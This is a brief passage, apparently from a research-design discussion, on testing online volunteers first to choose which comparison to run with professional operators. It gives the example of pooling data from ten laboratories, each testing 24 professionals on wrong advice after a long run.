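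Testing online volunteers would show which comparison is worth professional operators' time, though not how often professionals would miss a failure. For example, if the effect were largest for wrong advice after a long run, ten laboratories could each test 24 professionals in just the two groups needed for that comparison and pool the records.
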